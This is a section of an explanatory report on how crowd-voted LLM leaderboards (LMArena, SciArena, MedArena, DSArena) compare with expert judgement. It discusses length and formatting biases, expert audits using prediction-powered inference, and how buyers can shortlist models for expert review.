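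To deal with this, Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers choose and weight the kinds of prompt they care about and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten practitioners, enough to show how people might use it but not whether they would choose better models. In November 2025, LMArena published a simpler version, a ranking in which its eight largest occupational categories had equal weight and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

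Judging the front end of a website, the part visitors see and use, requires both votes and expert review. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a high score on what used to be WebDev Arena reflects skill at making appealing applications that work as the user intended. Voters can judge much of this by opening the page and pressing the buttons. They can't easily tell whether the page exposes customers' data or works with a blind visitor's screen reader. A company could therefore use votes to choose a model with good visual design, then have a developer review the code before launch.

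The coding ranking also depends on the system prompt, which is the same for every model. It tells the model that it is an expert engineer and designer and will get a $1 million tip for good work. A team that writes its own system prompt may get different results.

Medical advice needs expert review, because the errors are hard to see, a mistake can do great harm, and the best available answer may still be unsafe. Patients' votes can still show whether an explanation is clear, which doctors may judge badly. The questions should also come from the people who will use the tool. On its Showdown arena, Scale AI classified 61.2% of medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, so a ranking based on the public's health questions may be a poor guide for a hospital.

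### Arena Expert and harder prompts

Arena's expert leaderboard still lets anyone vote but filters the prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a DeepSeek model reads each prompt, without the answers, and infers whether it shows expert-style reasoning. Arena's help page attributes these prompts to "expert contributors", which suggests that Arena checks contributors' expertise more than it does.

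Filtering for expert prompts widens the score gaps between models. LMArena compared leaderboards based on equal numbers of votes, since small samples spread scores out by chance. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on ordinary prompts, 66 on an earlier selection of hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The effect on a single pair can be much larger. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts but 105 points ahead on expert ones, enough to win about 65% of battles between the two.

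A wider spread of scores makes it easier to tell models apart, but it doesn't show that the order is right, because a strong shared taste would also spread the scores. LMArena therefore compared the order with GDPval's, where professionals had judged the work. Five models appear in both rankings, which agree on nine of the ten pairs if the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 is used. The equal-weight ranking of all prompts agrees with GDPval on seven pairs rather than nine, partly because it places a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o above Grok 4.

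That is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the result depends on which version of Opus was tested in GDPval. With the version that doesn't reason before answering, the expert leaderboard also agrees on only seven pairs.

### SciArena and its researchers

SciArena is a pairwise leaderboard on which researchers vote instead of the general public. Users ask about scientific research, and two models use the same retrieved papers to write long answers with citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase with 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour's training. The site has since opened to the wider research community, and the January 2026 ranking drew on 20,832 votes.

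Unlike Search Arena's users, these voters rewarded only citations that supported the answer. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones, which made an answer less likely to win votes, had a weight of −0.154. Length mattered less than on Chatbot Arena, with a weight of 0.141 compared with about 0.25.

Expertise is a likely reason, but the sites differ in other ways. SciArena removes bold text, bullet points and other formatting before voting, and its trained researchers knew they were supposed to judge carefully. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that choosing who votes can reduce a bias that collecting more votes would not.

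Zhao and colleagues also asked researchers to judge some answers again after at least two weeks. The researchers repeated their first verdict 94% of the time, while two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed 82% of the time. Most of the disagreement between researchers therefore seems to come from lasting differences in taste or knowledge, though some may have remembered their first verdict.

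### Arenas for clinicians

MedArena, an arena for clinicians, checks American users' credentials through their professional registration or Doximity, a network for doctors. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes on 12 models by November 2025. That is about 260 votes per model, which leaves margins of error of around 40 points.

Presentation still influenced clinicians whose credentials had been checked. In their votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 88% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% to 27% higher among the French public on Compar:IA. The clinicians' figure is very uncertain, with a range of 35% to 174%, and lists had the opposite effect.

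Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons were about depth and detail, and only about a fifth were about accuracy. Many clinicians may have mentioned detail because both answers were accurate, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers could win too many votes.

A more controlled study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), gave 149 American physicians clinical questions from their own specialties. The physicians made 1,156 blind comparisons between OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, and three general models, separately judging accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points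 lower than its loss rate.

Even these matched specialists seemed to respond to length. Every system had more wins than losses on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or the doctors may have treated detail as a sign of accuracy. Length mattered least when doctors judged the sources, which suggests that asking a narrow question can make judgments less sensitive to irrelevant features.

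OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied the questions, which its users had asked. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors who didn't use the tool and on questions from HealthBench, but it remained in both cases.

Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study in which general models did better than specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. That study took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT and had 12 physicians grade answers one at a time against a rubric. In each study, then, the questions came from users of the kind of product that did well. A hospital could avoid this problem by collecting questions from its own staff before those staff choose a tool.

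### Reasons and logs in DSArena

Voters on *DSArena*, the arena for data science, can tick reasons for their choice. In the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason, voters cited completeness in 61%, accuracy in 48% and charts in 32%.

Grouping votes by the reason voters gave can produce separate rankings. Claude Opus 5 came first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among the votes that cited accuracy. A bank that cares about correct figures could start with the accuracy ranking, although a voter who ticks "more accurate" may not have checked anything.

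The site logs details of each analysis, such as its running time and number of charts, which help explain which reports win votes but not which are correct. With the models and the other measures held constant, a report with one standard deviation more charts had 68% higher odds of winning.

Three AI judges reviewed 500 of the comparisons. In 37, they agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 (41%), while the AI judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. With so few cases, the users' figure is consistent with choosing at random. The AI judges were likely to favour these reports because they had themselves judged them more correct. A statistician's review of the same 37 pairs would be inexpensive and would show whether the users or the AI judges were wrong.

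### Expert audits of crowd votes

An organiser can also have experts rejudge a random sample of battles, without seeing how the public voted, and use the difference between the expert and public votes to correct the crowd's result. In the example at the start of this section, the crowd gives A 53% of all votes. If the experts' share for A in the sample is 8 points lower than the crowd's, the corrected share is 45%.

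Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to Chatbot Arena data, with human votes as the small trusted sample and AI judgments as the large cheap one. The resulting ranges of possible ranks were more likely to include the true human ranking than ranges based on AI judgments alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to sites that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes, which most earlier versions did not allow.

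In an expert audit, the public's votes would be the cheap sample. How much they add depends on how often the public and the experts agree. The table shows what 400 audited battles would be worth in the example if the organiser gave the public's votes the best possible weight.

| Agreement between crowd and experts | Expert judgements that 400 audited battles are worth |
|---|---|
| 68% | About 460 |
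| 80% | About 620 |
| 90% | About 1,090 |

At Search Arena's rate of 68%, the votes would add little to the experts' verdicts on any one pair of models. An audit would be more useful if it revealed a bias that affected many pairs in the same way, such as a preference for long answers, because the organiser could then correct the whole leaderboard from one sample.

In a basic audit of SciArena, three of its authors reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and felt able to judge 133 of them. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. Auditors should also record which model gained from each mistake, because a 9% error rate could reverse a close result if most of the mistakes favour the same model.

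### Reference models and paired rankings

Organisers can use unchanged models to correct for voters' rising standards. But Chen and colleagues point out that these models still receive new prompts, so showing voters the same saved answers each year would be a stricter check. They also suggest asking voters after every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

Some arenas publish both a raw ranking and one adjusted for style. On MedArena the two rankings correlated at 0.96, so the adjustment made little difference for most models. It moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third, but the top models' margins of error were wide enough that any of them could have been first.

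A buyer can use the two rankings to decide where to spend money on experts. If one model leads another by a wide margin in both, presentation probably doesn't explain the lead. If they swap places, that pair is a good candidate for expert review. Using votes to narrow 12 models to three finalists cuts the number of pairs for experts to compare from 66 to three. At 400 judgements a pair, that is 1,200 expert judgements instead of 26,400. The buyer should add to the shortlist at least one model that did well on tests with known answers but poorly with voters, since experts would otherwise never see a model that the public underrates.
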